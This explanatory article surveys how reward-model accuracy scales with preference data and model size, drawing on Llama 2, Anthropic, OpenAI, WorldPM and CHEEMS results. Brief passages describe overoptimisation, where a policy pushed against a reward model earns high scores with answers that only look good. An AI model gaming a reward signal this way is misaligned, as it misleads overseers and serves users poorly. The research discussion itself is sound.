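# How reward models improve with more preference data, and whether their gains carry over to chat models

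## What is a reward model, and how is its accuracy measured?

A reward model is a language model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how highly human judges would rate the answer. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train a chat model. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind Meta's chat models of that name, reported that its reward models were still growing more accurate as more annotations came in. It also argued that, everything else being equal, an improvement in the reward model carries over directly into the chat model. If both claims hold, a developer who pays for more human comparisons can expect a better chat model. Testing these claims requires defining "accurate" and "better" carefully, because training produces several numbers that are easy to confuse.

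The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is now only one part of the training that follows a language model's initial training on text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it between instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond in a question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF mostly trains qualities that no program can check, such as tone, style and the many small things that make people prefer one answer to another.

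### From a prompt to a trained chat model

Collecting preference data starts with a model that already follows instructions. Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts, whereas OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), drew mainly on requests that customers had typed into an early version of the system. The model then produces two answers to each prompt. Meta sampled them from two variants of its model and varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, so that the answers would differ. An annotator then picks the better answer. Meta also required annotators to rate how much better it was, on a four-point scale from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure".

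Developers count preference data in comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer was chosen. Meta collected 1,418,091 of them. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, and every pair in a ranking counts as a comparison, so a single prompt gave 6 to 36 comparisons that overlapped heavily. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the comparisons into one pool, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so the team had to keep each prompt's comparisons together in training. A million comparisons from a million prompts therefore hold more information than a million taken from rankings of far fewer prompts.

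To build the reward model, developers usually copy a trained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Touvron and colleagues started from checkpoints of the chat model, reasoning that a reward model with less knowledge than the chat model might reward made-up facts. After training on the comparisons, the reward model can score any answer to any prompt without human input. Developers then train the chat model to produce answers that score higher. Researchers call the chat model the policy when they treat it as a distribution over possible answers.

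Developers can repeat the cycle, and Meta did so through five successive versions, collecting annotations in weekly batches. Each improved policy writes somewhat different answers from the last, and Touvron and colleagues warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those in its training data. The new comparisons therefore enlarged the training data and helped keep the reward model accurate on the latest policy's answers.

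### The loss, worked through on one pair

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes a pair of answers from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. Two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer.

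Training needs a rule that links scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A difference of zero gives even odds, and a difference of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice the annotator actually made:

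$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 1.0, the gap is +1 and the loss is 0.313. If the scores are swapped, the gap is −1 and the loss rises to 1.313. The table lists a few other gaps for the same pair.

| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Probability given to the annotator's choice | Loss | Counts as correct? |
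|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | yes |
| +1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | yes |
| +0.1 | 0.525 | 0.644 | yes |
| −0.1 | 0.475 | 0.744 | no |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | no |

Accuracy records only the last column, so it behaves quite differently from the loss. Training that widens the gap from +0.1 to +3 cuts the loss by more than nine tenths but leaves accuracy on this pair unchanged. Moving the gap from −0.1 to +0.1 barely changes the loss, but the pair is now ranked correctly. Over a whole test set, one measure can improve while the other gets worse. For example, a reward model with a gap of +1 on seven of ten comparisons and −0.1 on the other three has an accuracy of 70% and an average loss of 0.44. Another, with a gap of +1 on eight and −4 on two, has a higher accuracy of 80% but an average loss of 1.05, because the logarithm makes the loss large for confident mistakes.

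The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing, and the added constant can vary from prompt to prompt. Comparisons therefore cannot show what a score of 2.0 means on its own, or whether a 2.0 on one prompt is as good as a 2.0 on another. Developers set the zero point by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI study that trained models to summarise Reddit posts, shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effect, and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

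### What an accuracy figure means

A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons (those not used in training) in which it gives the higher score to the answer the annotator chose. Guessing gives 50%, so 60% is a modest result. Accuracy near 100% is unattainable, at least on ordinary chat data, because people disagree about which answer is better. InstructGPT's trained labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

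A reward model's accuracy depends on the test set as well as the model. Meta's helpfulness reward model scored 63.2% on Meta's own helpfulness comparisons, 72.0% on a public set of helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic and 80.0% on a set that Stanford researchers had assembled. Within Meta's own set, it scored 80.7% on pairs whose annotators had marked the chosen answer "significantly better", but only 54.7%, close to guessing, on pairs in the category for the weakest preferences. A developer could therefore raise the average by testing on easier pairs. Sampling error also matters when differences in accuracy are small. On 1,000 comparisons, an accuracy near 63% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

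*DualEval* (2026) reports a similar spread between two reward models tested on the same human-labelled pairs, excluding ties. The publicly available model picked the human winner in 57% of coding pairs and 71% of mathematics pairs, while a proprietary model did so in 74% and 88%. Excluding ties probably raises both models' scores, because it removes pairs that people found hard to separate.

Some benchmarks use a different format, which changes what the percentage means. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward model four answers, only one of which is correct, so guessing scores 25%. In most of its subject areas, the correct answer is also determined by some form of checking, such as a program that tests whether the answer followed an instruction, rather than by an annotator's preference. A score of 70% there is therefore not comparable to 70% on Meta's pairs.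 One subject area, which covers questions with several equally good answers, replaces plain accuracy with a measure that accounts for the size of the score gaps. Pairwise accuracy is still the usual headline number, and it is the primary metric in *LegalRewardBench* (October 2026).

### Three ways to use the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the chat model unchanged. The chat model writes N answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. Only the order of the scores matters, not the gaps between them. Best-of-N is therefore the use closest to what accuracy measures, although picking the best of 64 answers is a different task from ranking two. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, reports pairwise accuracy and best-of-N accuracy separately.

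In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer samples several answers per prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one and trains the policy to imitate it. This builds the improvement into the model's weights, so the model no longer has to generate extra samples when people use it. Meta relied on this method alone up to its fourth RLHF version, sampling only from its largest model (70 billion parameters) and training the smaller ones on that model's best answers. "Rejection sampling" can also mean plain best-of-N, as it does in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

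Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy continuously. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from, and KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would rarely have given. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in practice the score usually arrives once, at the end of the answer, while the penalty applies at every token (a word or piece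 of a word). The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the score. At the exact optimum of this objective, if one answer scores $\beta$ higher than another, its odds against the other are $e$ (about 2.7) times what they were under the starting model. Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-N, therefore depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which accuracy ignores.

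Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It makes the policy less likely to collapse into a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's output similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are somewhat reliable.

KL divergence also gives a rough measure of how hard a developer has pushed against a reward model, and for best-of-N a simple formula supplies it:

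$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}N} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Each answer the policy might give can be represented by the percentile of its score, $u$, which is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random answer. The highest of N draws has density $N u^{N-1}$. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, $\log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. For the highest of N draws, $\mathbb{E}[\log u]$ equals $-1/N$, so the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. With natural logarithms, this is about 0.6 for N = 4 and 3.2 for N = 64. It grows slowly after that, reaching only 5.9 at N = 1,000.

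The formula is an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers state it as an exact equality. It is close to the true divergence when every possible answer is improbable, as with long free-form replies, because the N samples then rarely repeat. It is a poor estimate for short replies. If a model can only say yes or no, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large N becomes.

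### Accuracy, score and human judgement

A reward model's accuracy is how often it picks the preferred answer in a fixed set of comparisons, and it can be computed before any chat model is trained on the reward model's scores. The score is the reward model's rating of a chat model's answers. Human judgement is people's rating of the same answers, and it is the measure developers ultimately care about.

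A rising reward model score is weak evidence on its own that answers have improved. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of N answers beats a single fresh answer, by the reward model's own scoring, at most N/(N+1) of the time, and comes close to that limit when answers rarely repeat. For N = 64 the limit is 98.5%. This result doesn't depend on the scores being accurate, so a reward model that assigned scores at random would produce the same win rate, but people would notice no improvement. Trained reward models do better than that, but their scores still differ from human judgement. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised a policy hard enough against one of their reward models, human preference for its summaries fell below what the scores predicted, an effect called overoptimisation.

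The Llama 2 evaluation used all three kinds of number. During development, the team compared candidate models using reward-model scores, which cost less than human evaluation, and used human raters for major versions. By its third RLHF version, the chat model was ahead of ChatGPT according to Meta's own reward models. With GPT-4 as the judge, the final version still won more than 60% of the time, but its lead was smaller. Human raters compared the 70-billion-parameter model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, with three raters per prompt. They preferred the Llama 2 model in 36% of cases and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and called the other 31.5% ties. The prompt sets differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the reward-model scores showed a clearer win than the human ratings did.

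*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper, calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of human labellers who trained it. A good result then shows that the model has learned to satisfy those labellers, including their quirks, which may not be what other people want. The InstructGPT team therefore hired a second group of labellers who had produced none of the training data, and found that they also preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-3's.

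## How much accuracy does each doubling of data or model size add?

Doubling the number of comparisons usually raises a reward model's accuracy by one or two percentage points when the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. The best estimates of this rate come from smaller experiments at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the Llama 2 paper, Touvron and colleagues reported only the general shape of their curve, which was still rising when they had used all their data. The smaller experiments suggest that a curve like theirs could keep rising for a long time, but that each further point of accuracy would take many more comparisons than the last.

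### The Llama 2 experiment

Meta's annotators delivered 14 weekly batches of comparisons, covering helpfulness and safety. Each batch was larger than the one before, partly because more annotators joined and partly because they got faster with practice. The last batch held more comparisons than the first six combined.

| Batches so far | Total comparisons | Size of latest batch | Growth in total from latest batch |
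|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | – |
| 4 | 88,985 | 36,206 | 69% |
| 7 | 280,494 | 84,388 | 43% |
| 10 | 639,693 | 136,729 | 27% |
| 14 | 1,418,091 | 249,356 | 21% |

To study scaling, Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned reward models of several sizes on this growing stock of data. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones trained on a similar amount of data. Accuracy had not levelled off by the end, which they took as a sign that more annotation would improve it further. They trained the reward models for only one pass over the data because they had found that longer training could cause overfitting.

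Meta's full training set had 2.9 million comparisons, about twice as many as the table shows. The other 1.5 million came from public datasets, including over a million from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Meta had used public data to get its first reward models working and kept it in the mixture because it did no visible harm. The scaling experiment, however, tracked the growth of the in-house collection.

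Meta's helpfulness model ranked 63.2% of Meta's helpfulness pairs correctly, and the final safety model ranked 64.5% of the held-out safety pairs correctly. GPT-4, prompted to choose the better of two answers, scored 58.6% and 58.1%. A public reward model from the Open Assistant project did little better than guessing, at 53.8% and 53.4%. Training on over a million purpose-made comparisons therefore put Meta's models 4.6 and 6.4 points ahead of GPT-4, which had no training on Meta's annotations. Some of that lead probably comes from fitting these particular annotators and guidelines. Each of Meta's two models did best on its own kind of data, and the safety model ranked only 56.2% of the helpfulness pairs correctly.

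### The pairs became harder as the data grew

The content of the data also changed as its volume grew over the 14 weeks. As the chat model improved, annotators more often faced two good answers, so the share of pairs they marked "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply and the share marked "significantly better" fell. Meta also asked annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and move to more complex ones. The average response grew from 159 to 259 tokens, and the average example, including any earlier conversation, grew from 547 to 1,008. When the team sampled answers to the prompts in each batch and scored them with a reward model, both the highest and median scores fell over time, which suggests the later prompts were harder.

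Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had already found that good answers are difficult to rank, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). When they tested only pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They offered several reasons: telling sophisticated answers apart may take more ability, the training data contains fewer of them, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores.

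The test data in the Llama 2 project changed along with the training data. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each weekly batch and pooled them into its test sets. Each batch therefore counts about equally in the pool, although the batches contributed very unequal amounts of training data. The last four batches supplied 55% of all comparisons but make up only 29% of a pool built this way.

How this affects the curve depends on which test pairs were used to score each reward model. If all were scored on the full pool, the reward models trained on only the first few batches had to rank answers from chat models that did not exist when annotators produced their training data. The training data for later reward models included such comparisons. Some of the rise would then come from a closer match between training and test data, and more data alone would have produced a flatter curve.

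A test that grew alongside the training data would distort the curve in the opposite direction. Meta's helpfulness model scored 80.7% on the clearest pairs and 54.7% on the closest, so it would score 67.7% on a test split evenly between the two and 62.5% if the clear pairs made up only 30%. These shares are hypothetical, but they show that a change in the mix alone can lower a reward model's accuracy by five points. If the mix shifted this way as the test grew, a level curve would be a sign of improvement.

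Even an exact reading of Meta's curve would not give the value of a doubling, because the effect of more data is mixed with the effect of fresher data. An experiment that shuffled all 14 batches together, trained on random subsets of different sizes and used one test set throughout would separate these effects better. Meta's design was closer to what a developer experiences, since new annotations always come from the latest chat model.

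### Three earlier measurements

Before Llama 2, three projects had measured these gains. In the OpenAI summarisation study, Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of the data, up to around 65,000 comparisons, added about 1.1 points of accuracy. Each doubling of the reward model's size added about 1.8 points.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) provides OpenAI's next estimate, from a system that answered questions by searching the web and citing what it found. The team collected about 21,500 comparisons of its answers, almost all on questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They trained the final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 0.4. With 5,500 test pairs, the standard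 error is roughly 0.6 points, so the gain from a single doubling of model size would be hard to distinguish from noise. The team could estimate that gain only because their models ranged from 760 million to 175 billion parameters.

Anthropic's measurement covered the widest range of model sizes. Bai and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on conversations between crowdworkers and Anthropic's models. Their main dataset contained about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons. Rather than train a separate model on each amount of data, they trained each model for one pass at a fixed learning rate and tested it along the way. A model halfway through its only pass has seen half the data, so its accuracy at that point can stand in for that of a model trained on half as much. On the helpfulness data alone, the results roughly fitted this formula:

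$$A \approx 0.72 + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{80{,}000} + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{100\ \text{billion}}$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy, $D$ is the number of comparisons and $P$ is the number of parameters in the reward model. With 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons, both logarithms are zero and the formula gives 72%. The biggest model in the experiment was about half that size, with 52 billion parameters, and the formula gives 71.5% for it at the same amount of data.

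If the formula in Bai and colleagues' paper uses natural logarithms, doubling the data adds 0.015 × 0.693, or about 1.0 points of accuracy, and doubling the parameters adds 0.007 × 0.693, or about 0.5 points. They did not state the base beside the formula, but elsewhere in the paper they give log(64) as about 4.2, which is true only of natural logarithms. That base also fits the other studies better, since with base-ten logarithms the gain from doubling the data would be only 0.45 points, well below the OpenAI estimates.

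| Study | Type of answer | Gain per doubling of data | Gain per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Nakano and colleagues | Long answers with web references | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |
| Bai and colleagues | Helpful conversation | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |

The three estimates for data are fairly close, given how different the tasks were. The estimates for model size differ more. Doubling the parameters added more accuracy than doubling the data in the summarisation study, but less in the other two, so it is unclear which a developer should spend on. By the Anthropic formula, a developer would need about 4.4 times as many parameters to match the gain from twice as much data. Increasing the parameters 4,000-fold, from 13 million to 52 billion, adds just under six points.

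### What another point of accuracy costs

A constant gain per doubling sounds encouraging until one counts the comparisons. If accuracy rises by $b$ times the natural logarithm of the data, then a gain of $g$ requires the dataset to grow by a factor of

$$\frac{D_{\text{new}}}{D_{\text{old}}} = e^{g/b}$$

With Anthropic's value of $b = 0.015$, raising accuracy from 72% to 75% ($g = 0.03$) takes $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as many comparisons, an increase from 80,000 to about 591,000. The next three points require another factor of 7.4. The table applies the formula to a reward model with 100 billion parameters.

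| Accuracy | Comparisons needed | Extra comparisons for the last point |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 80,000 | – |
| 73% | 156,000 | 76,000 |
| 74% | 303,000 | 148,000 |
| 75% | 591,000 | 288,000 |
| 76% | 1,150,000 | 560,000 |
| 77% | 2,240,000 | 1,090,000 |
| 78% | 4,370,000 | 2,130,000 |

The rows beyond about 100,000 comparisons extrapolate past Anthropic's data, so they illustrate how the data requirement grows rather than forecast what a developer would find. Each extra point takes nearly twice as many additional comparisons as the one before it. Gaining the same three points through model size alone would be even less practical, since under the formula it would take about 73 times as many parameters.

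The accuracy gained from one more comparison is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset. The formula gives a gain of about 0.019 points for another thousand comparisons when the dataset has 80,000, and about 0.001 points when it has 1.4 million. Later comparisons are no easier to annotate, and those late in the Llama 2 project were probably harder because the two answers had become so similar.

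These figures help explain why Meta saw no plateau. A logarithmic curve gets flatter when plotted against the number of comparisons, but it never levels off, because every doubling adds the same amount. Meta's total grew 255-fold between the first batch and the last, which is almost exactly eight doublings. At Anthropic's rate, that would have added about 8.3 points, with 5.9 from the first seven batches and only 2.4 from the last seven, even though the last seven held four fifths of the data. Meta's own rate may have been different, since it used different prompts, annotators and models.

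The growing batches would also have hidden the diminishing returns from anyone watching week by week. Meta's total grew by 21% to 23% in each of the last four weeks. If accuracy rose logarithmically with data, this steady growth would have added about the same amount every week, roughly 0.3 points at Anthropic's rate. To sustain that growth, Meta had to enlarge its weekly batch from about 137,000 comparisons in the eleventh week to about 249,000 in the fourteenth. Another doubling would then have required 1.4 million more comparisons, as many as Meta had collected in the whole project.

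So Touvron and colleagues were right that more annotation could bring more improvement, but it's hard to estimate from the lack of a plateau how much improvement a given budget would buy, and impossible to tell where the curve would eventually stop. The logarithmic formula must fail at some point because it eventually gives accuracies above 100%, and disagreement between annotators keeps the maximum below that. Over a few doublings, a curve bending slowly towards such a limit can look much like a logarithmic one.

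At this scale, changing the training method can be cheaper than collecting more data. Meta subtracted a margin from the score gap in its helpfulness model's loss, using a larger margin for pairs marked "significantly better" so that training pushed their scores further apart. Average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 63.0%, though the exact gain is uncertain because half a point is close to the sampling error of a test set with several thousand pairs. At Anthropic's rate, gaining half a point through annotation would have taken roughly 560,000 comparisons on top of the 1.4 million. A second change, which taught the safety model to separate safe from unsafe answers, raised that model's accuracy from 63.7% to 64.5%.

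### When more data does not help

Bai and colleagues did not claim that their formula applied to all preference data, and they found no similarly simple pattern in the OpenAI summarisation comparisons. When they trained the same range of models on those comparisons, accuracy did not rise smoothly with size, and behaviour changed quite abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with several billion. They suggested that this might be related to the summaries having been written by a model with 6 billion parameters. Perhaps a reward model much smaller than the one that wrote the summaries misses differences that a larger one can detect, though they did not test this. Even on their own data, the trends were less regular when they mixed helpfulness comparisons with comparisons from attempts to provoke harmful answers.

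The abrupt change makes it hard to plan purchases of data or computing power from small pilot runs. A developer who tested only models below a few hundred million parameters on the summarisation data could not have predicted how larger ones would behave. The original study of that data reported a gain of 1.8 points per doubling of parameters, which now looks more like an average over an uneven curve than a constant.

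The choice of test set matters at least as much. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on increasingly large portions of four public datasets, each with about 30,000 to 200,000 examples. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's release of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and SafeRLHF, from Peking University, focuses on safety. The LMSYS set contains votes from a public website where people compare chatbots, and UltraFeedback contains answers and rankings that language models produced. The base models had 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the largest came in two versions, one already trained for chat.

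Training reward models on more data made them more accurate on held-out examples from the same dataset. The 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones did. The SafeRLHF dataset gave the largest average gains, between 2.4 and 4.7 points per doubling depending on the model. That was several times the gain from Anthropic's helpful-conversation data.

The second test was RewardBench, a public benchmark with separate sections for chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Adding data often made no difference to the score and sometimes lowered it. The choice of dataset mattered more. UltraFeedback did best on chat at every size, HH-RLHF on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety. In one comparison, a model trained on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. A developer looking only at held-out accuracy would have thought every dataset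 worth extending, but most of the improvement on RewardBench came within about the first 10,000 examples.

Shen and colleagues also measured how much of each dataset a reward model needs to reach 95% of its final held-out accuracy. For HH-RLHF, between 10% and 25% was enough, depending on the model, while SafeRLHF required at least half. A logarithmic curve would produce the HH-RLHF result even if none of the data were redundant. If a reward model ends at 70%, then 95% of that is 66.5%. At Anthropic's rate of one point per doubling, the model would reach 66.5% with just under 10% of the data, and the other 90% would add the last 3.5 points. Guessing scores 50%, so those points are more than a sixth of the model's 20-point gain over guessing.

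The Llama 2 results offer weak evidence that preference data from one source adds little accuracy on pairs from another. Anthropic's formula predicts about 72% accuracy for a reward model with tens of billions of parameters trained on the roughly 120,000 comparisons in Anthropic's public helpfulness dataset. Meta's helpfulness model scored the same on that dataset, even though its training data combined a sample of those comparisons with a far larger collection of Meta's own. The match could be partly luck, because Meta didn't use all of the public data and the two teams may have used different test pairs. But it fits Shen and colleagues' finding that comparisons mainly improve accuracy on similar pairs.

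Meta's rising curve may not generalise to other data, because its training and test pairs both came from Meta's own chat models. The curve is evidence that more data of that kind improves accuracy on similar answers. A developer who used a large public dataset instead might see a much smaller benefit. However, Shen and colleagues tested reward models only up to 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may transfer better between sources.

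### A later replication in Chinese

More recent models show the same general trends in Chinese. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Chinese preference dataset and a benchmark labeled entirely by humans. One part of the benchmark uses prompts from public datasets, and the other uses instructions from real users. Accuracy on both parts rose with more training pairs. It also rose with model size, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, across reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Starting from a plain pretrained model or one already trained to follow instructions made no significant difference.

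The dataset contains 37,618 comparisons labeled by humans and 332,370 labeled by the chat model GPT-4o, nearly nine times as many. A 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on the human labels was right on 85.2% of pairs with public prompts and 82.3% of pairs with user instructions. Training on the unfiltered GPT-4o labels gave 77.8% and 74.3%. At Anthropic's rate, nine times as much data should add about three points, but the model trained on the larger set scored more than seven points lower. The human labels had an advantage in this test because the benchmark's own labels came from the same annotation procedure. However, the model trained on them also scored higher on the English RewardBench, at 89.7% versus 82.2%.

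Wen and colleagues then used a reward model trained on the human labels to remove inconsistent GPT-4o labels, and corrected for a bias towards longer answers. These two steps raised accuracy to 83.7% and 82.6%, closing most of the gap without further human annotation. Combining the cleaned GPT-4o labels with the human ones gave the best result, 85.7% and 83.2%, but this was less than one point above the human labels alone, even though the dataset was many times larger. Because the GPT-4o labels were filtered with a reward model trained on the human labels, the extra comparisons may have contained little information that the human labels lacked.

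## Does accuracy keep rising with millions of comparisons?

Meta's scaling curve ended at 1.4 million comparisons. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used about ten times as many, drawn from votes on public forums instead of paid annotation. With more data, its reward models kept getting better at detecting flawed answers, and the largest one also got better at recognising correct answers. The models did not get better at predicting which of two ordinary answers a person would prefer. Developers buy human comparisons mainly to predict such preferences, so this result limits how far they can extrapolate Meta's rising curve.

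### Fifteen million pairs from forum votes

The WorldPM team, from Alibaba's Qwen group and Fudan University, built its preference pairs from StackExchange. For each question, they sampled two replies with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and labeled the higher-voted one as preferred. A reply accepted by the person asking received one extra vote. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss and a single pass over the data.

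They chose StackExchange after training the 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. Its RewardBench score was 84.4% with StackExchange data, 77.0% with Reddit and 69.0% with Quora. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%, so the range of topics mattered little. Training on pairs whose vote counts differed by 11 or more, rather than by one or two, raised the RewardBench score by about five points but lowered the score on another benchmark, RM-Bench, by about four.

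These scores show that preference data can transfer to quite different prompts, but adding more of it helped less. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2 million StackExchange pairs. It agreed with 63.1% of votes from Chatbot Arena, the public website where people compare chatbots, compared with 62.8% for the model trained on 800,000 pairs. Its RewardBench score rose by 1.5 points, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points on RMB, a benchmark whose GPT-4 labels were checked by people.

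### Which tests improved

During the main training runs, the team measured loss on 12 outside test sets in three groups. Adversarial tests pair a sound answer with one that reads well but contains a planted error, goes off topic or leaves something out. Objective tests use questions with checkable answers in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and instruction following, and the correct answer counts as preferred. Subjective tests use preferences from Chatbot Arena votes, trained annotators' ratings in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and GPT-4's labels in RMB.

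| Type of test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | Loss fell as a power law | Loss fell as a power law | Loss fell as a power law |
| Objective (6 sets) | No improvement on any set | Weak improvement on two sets, rising loss on harder ones | Loss fell on all six |
| Subjective (3 sets) | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend, and little different from 7 billion |

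Under a power law, each doubling of the data cuts the loss by the same proportion. The adversarial result matters for RLHF because a policy can get high scores with answers that look good but contain these flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models miss such flaws partly because they were trained on too little data.

On two objective test sets, HumanEvalPack (coding) and GPQA (difficult science questions), the 7-billion-parameter model's loss rose with training while the 72-billion-parameter model's fell. A pilot at 7 billion parameters would therefore have been misleading about the larger model. The experiment tested only three sizes, so it can't show where between 7 and 72 billion parameters the trend reverses.

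The team also reported that after about 12.6 million pairs, the largest model's training loss dropped suddenly and its gradients spiked. They called this a "moment of epiphany" and took it as a sign that the model had found a more general representation of preferences. A single event late in one run is weak evidence for that, since a change in the data at that point could also have caused it.

### Does writing style explain the flat results?

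Wang and colleagues suspected that style was hiding progress on the subjective tests. If voters favour long, heavily formatted answers and the reward model learns to care less about length, its agreement with those voters can stall even as its judgement of content improves. To check, they added style to the prediction for each pair:

$$R = \alpha D + \beta^{\top} Z$$

Here $D$ is the difference between the two reward-model scores, and $Z$ holds the differences in length in tokens and in the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Each difference in $Z$ is divided by the two answers' total, so answers of 300 and 100 tokens give a length entry of 200/400, or 0.5, before a final normalisation. The team chose the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimise the loss on the test labels. If longer answers tend to win in those labels, $\beta$ accounts for that, and the reward model is judged on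 what length and formatting cannot predict. For the version without style control, the team set $\beta$ to zero.

Style control can only lower the loss or leave it unchanged, because its weights are fitted to the test's own labels. A gap between the two versions therefore proves little by itself. The widening of the gap with more training data and larger models is more informative, because one would expect it if the reward model's preferences were drifting away from the voters' taste in style.

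Results on held-out StackExchange pairs were similar. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of pairs where voters preferred the longer reply, but on only 57% of pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose roughly logarithmically with the amount of data. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from pairs where choosing the longer reply would have been wrong. The model's choices at first depended on length more than the human votes did, but this dependence weakened as training continued.

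Controlling for style revealed a benefit of model size on the human-labelled tests, where the 72-billion-parameter model now beat the 7-billion one, though it stayed slightly behind on GPT-4's labels. The loss still did not improve as training went on, so there was no sign of a benefit from more data. Style is least able to explain why the loss did not fall on HelpSteer2, because its annotators followed detailed guidelines and controlling for style barely changed the results.

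Overconfidence does not seem to explain the plateau. A reward model that spreads its scores too widely has a high loss even if it ranks responses well, but the plateau remained after fitting $\alpha$, which corrects the overall scale of the scores. Perhaps forum voters and chat users value different qualities, such as tone, that length and formatting don't capture. Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict of this kind but leave the question open.

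They also tested whether unreliable votes caused the plateau, using existing 70- and 72-billion-parameter reward models to remove pairs where the model's scores contradicted the votes. Filtering 2 million pairs this way raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes from 63.1% to 63.7% at best. When they trained only on pairs that one of the filters had removed, accuracy was about 38%, well below chance, so the model had learned roughly the opposite preferences from those pairs. Removing them still made little difference, which suggests that bad forum labels are not the main reason for the plateau. They concluded that progress on subjective preferences depends more on better annotation and better preference modelling than on additional forum data.

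### Choosing and training chat answers

To see how the reward models affected a chat model's answers, Wang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 256 answers to each prompt and used WorldPM to choose one. They did this on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, with versions of WorldPM saved at different points in training. Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge.

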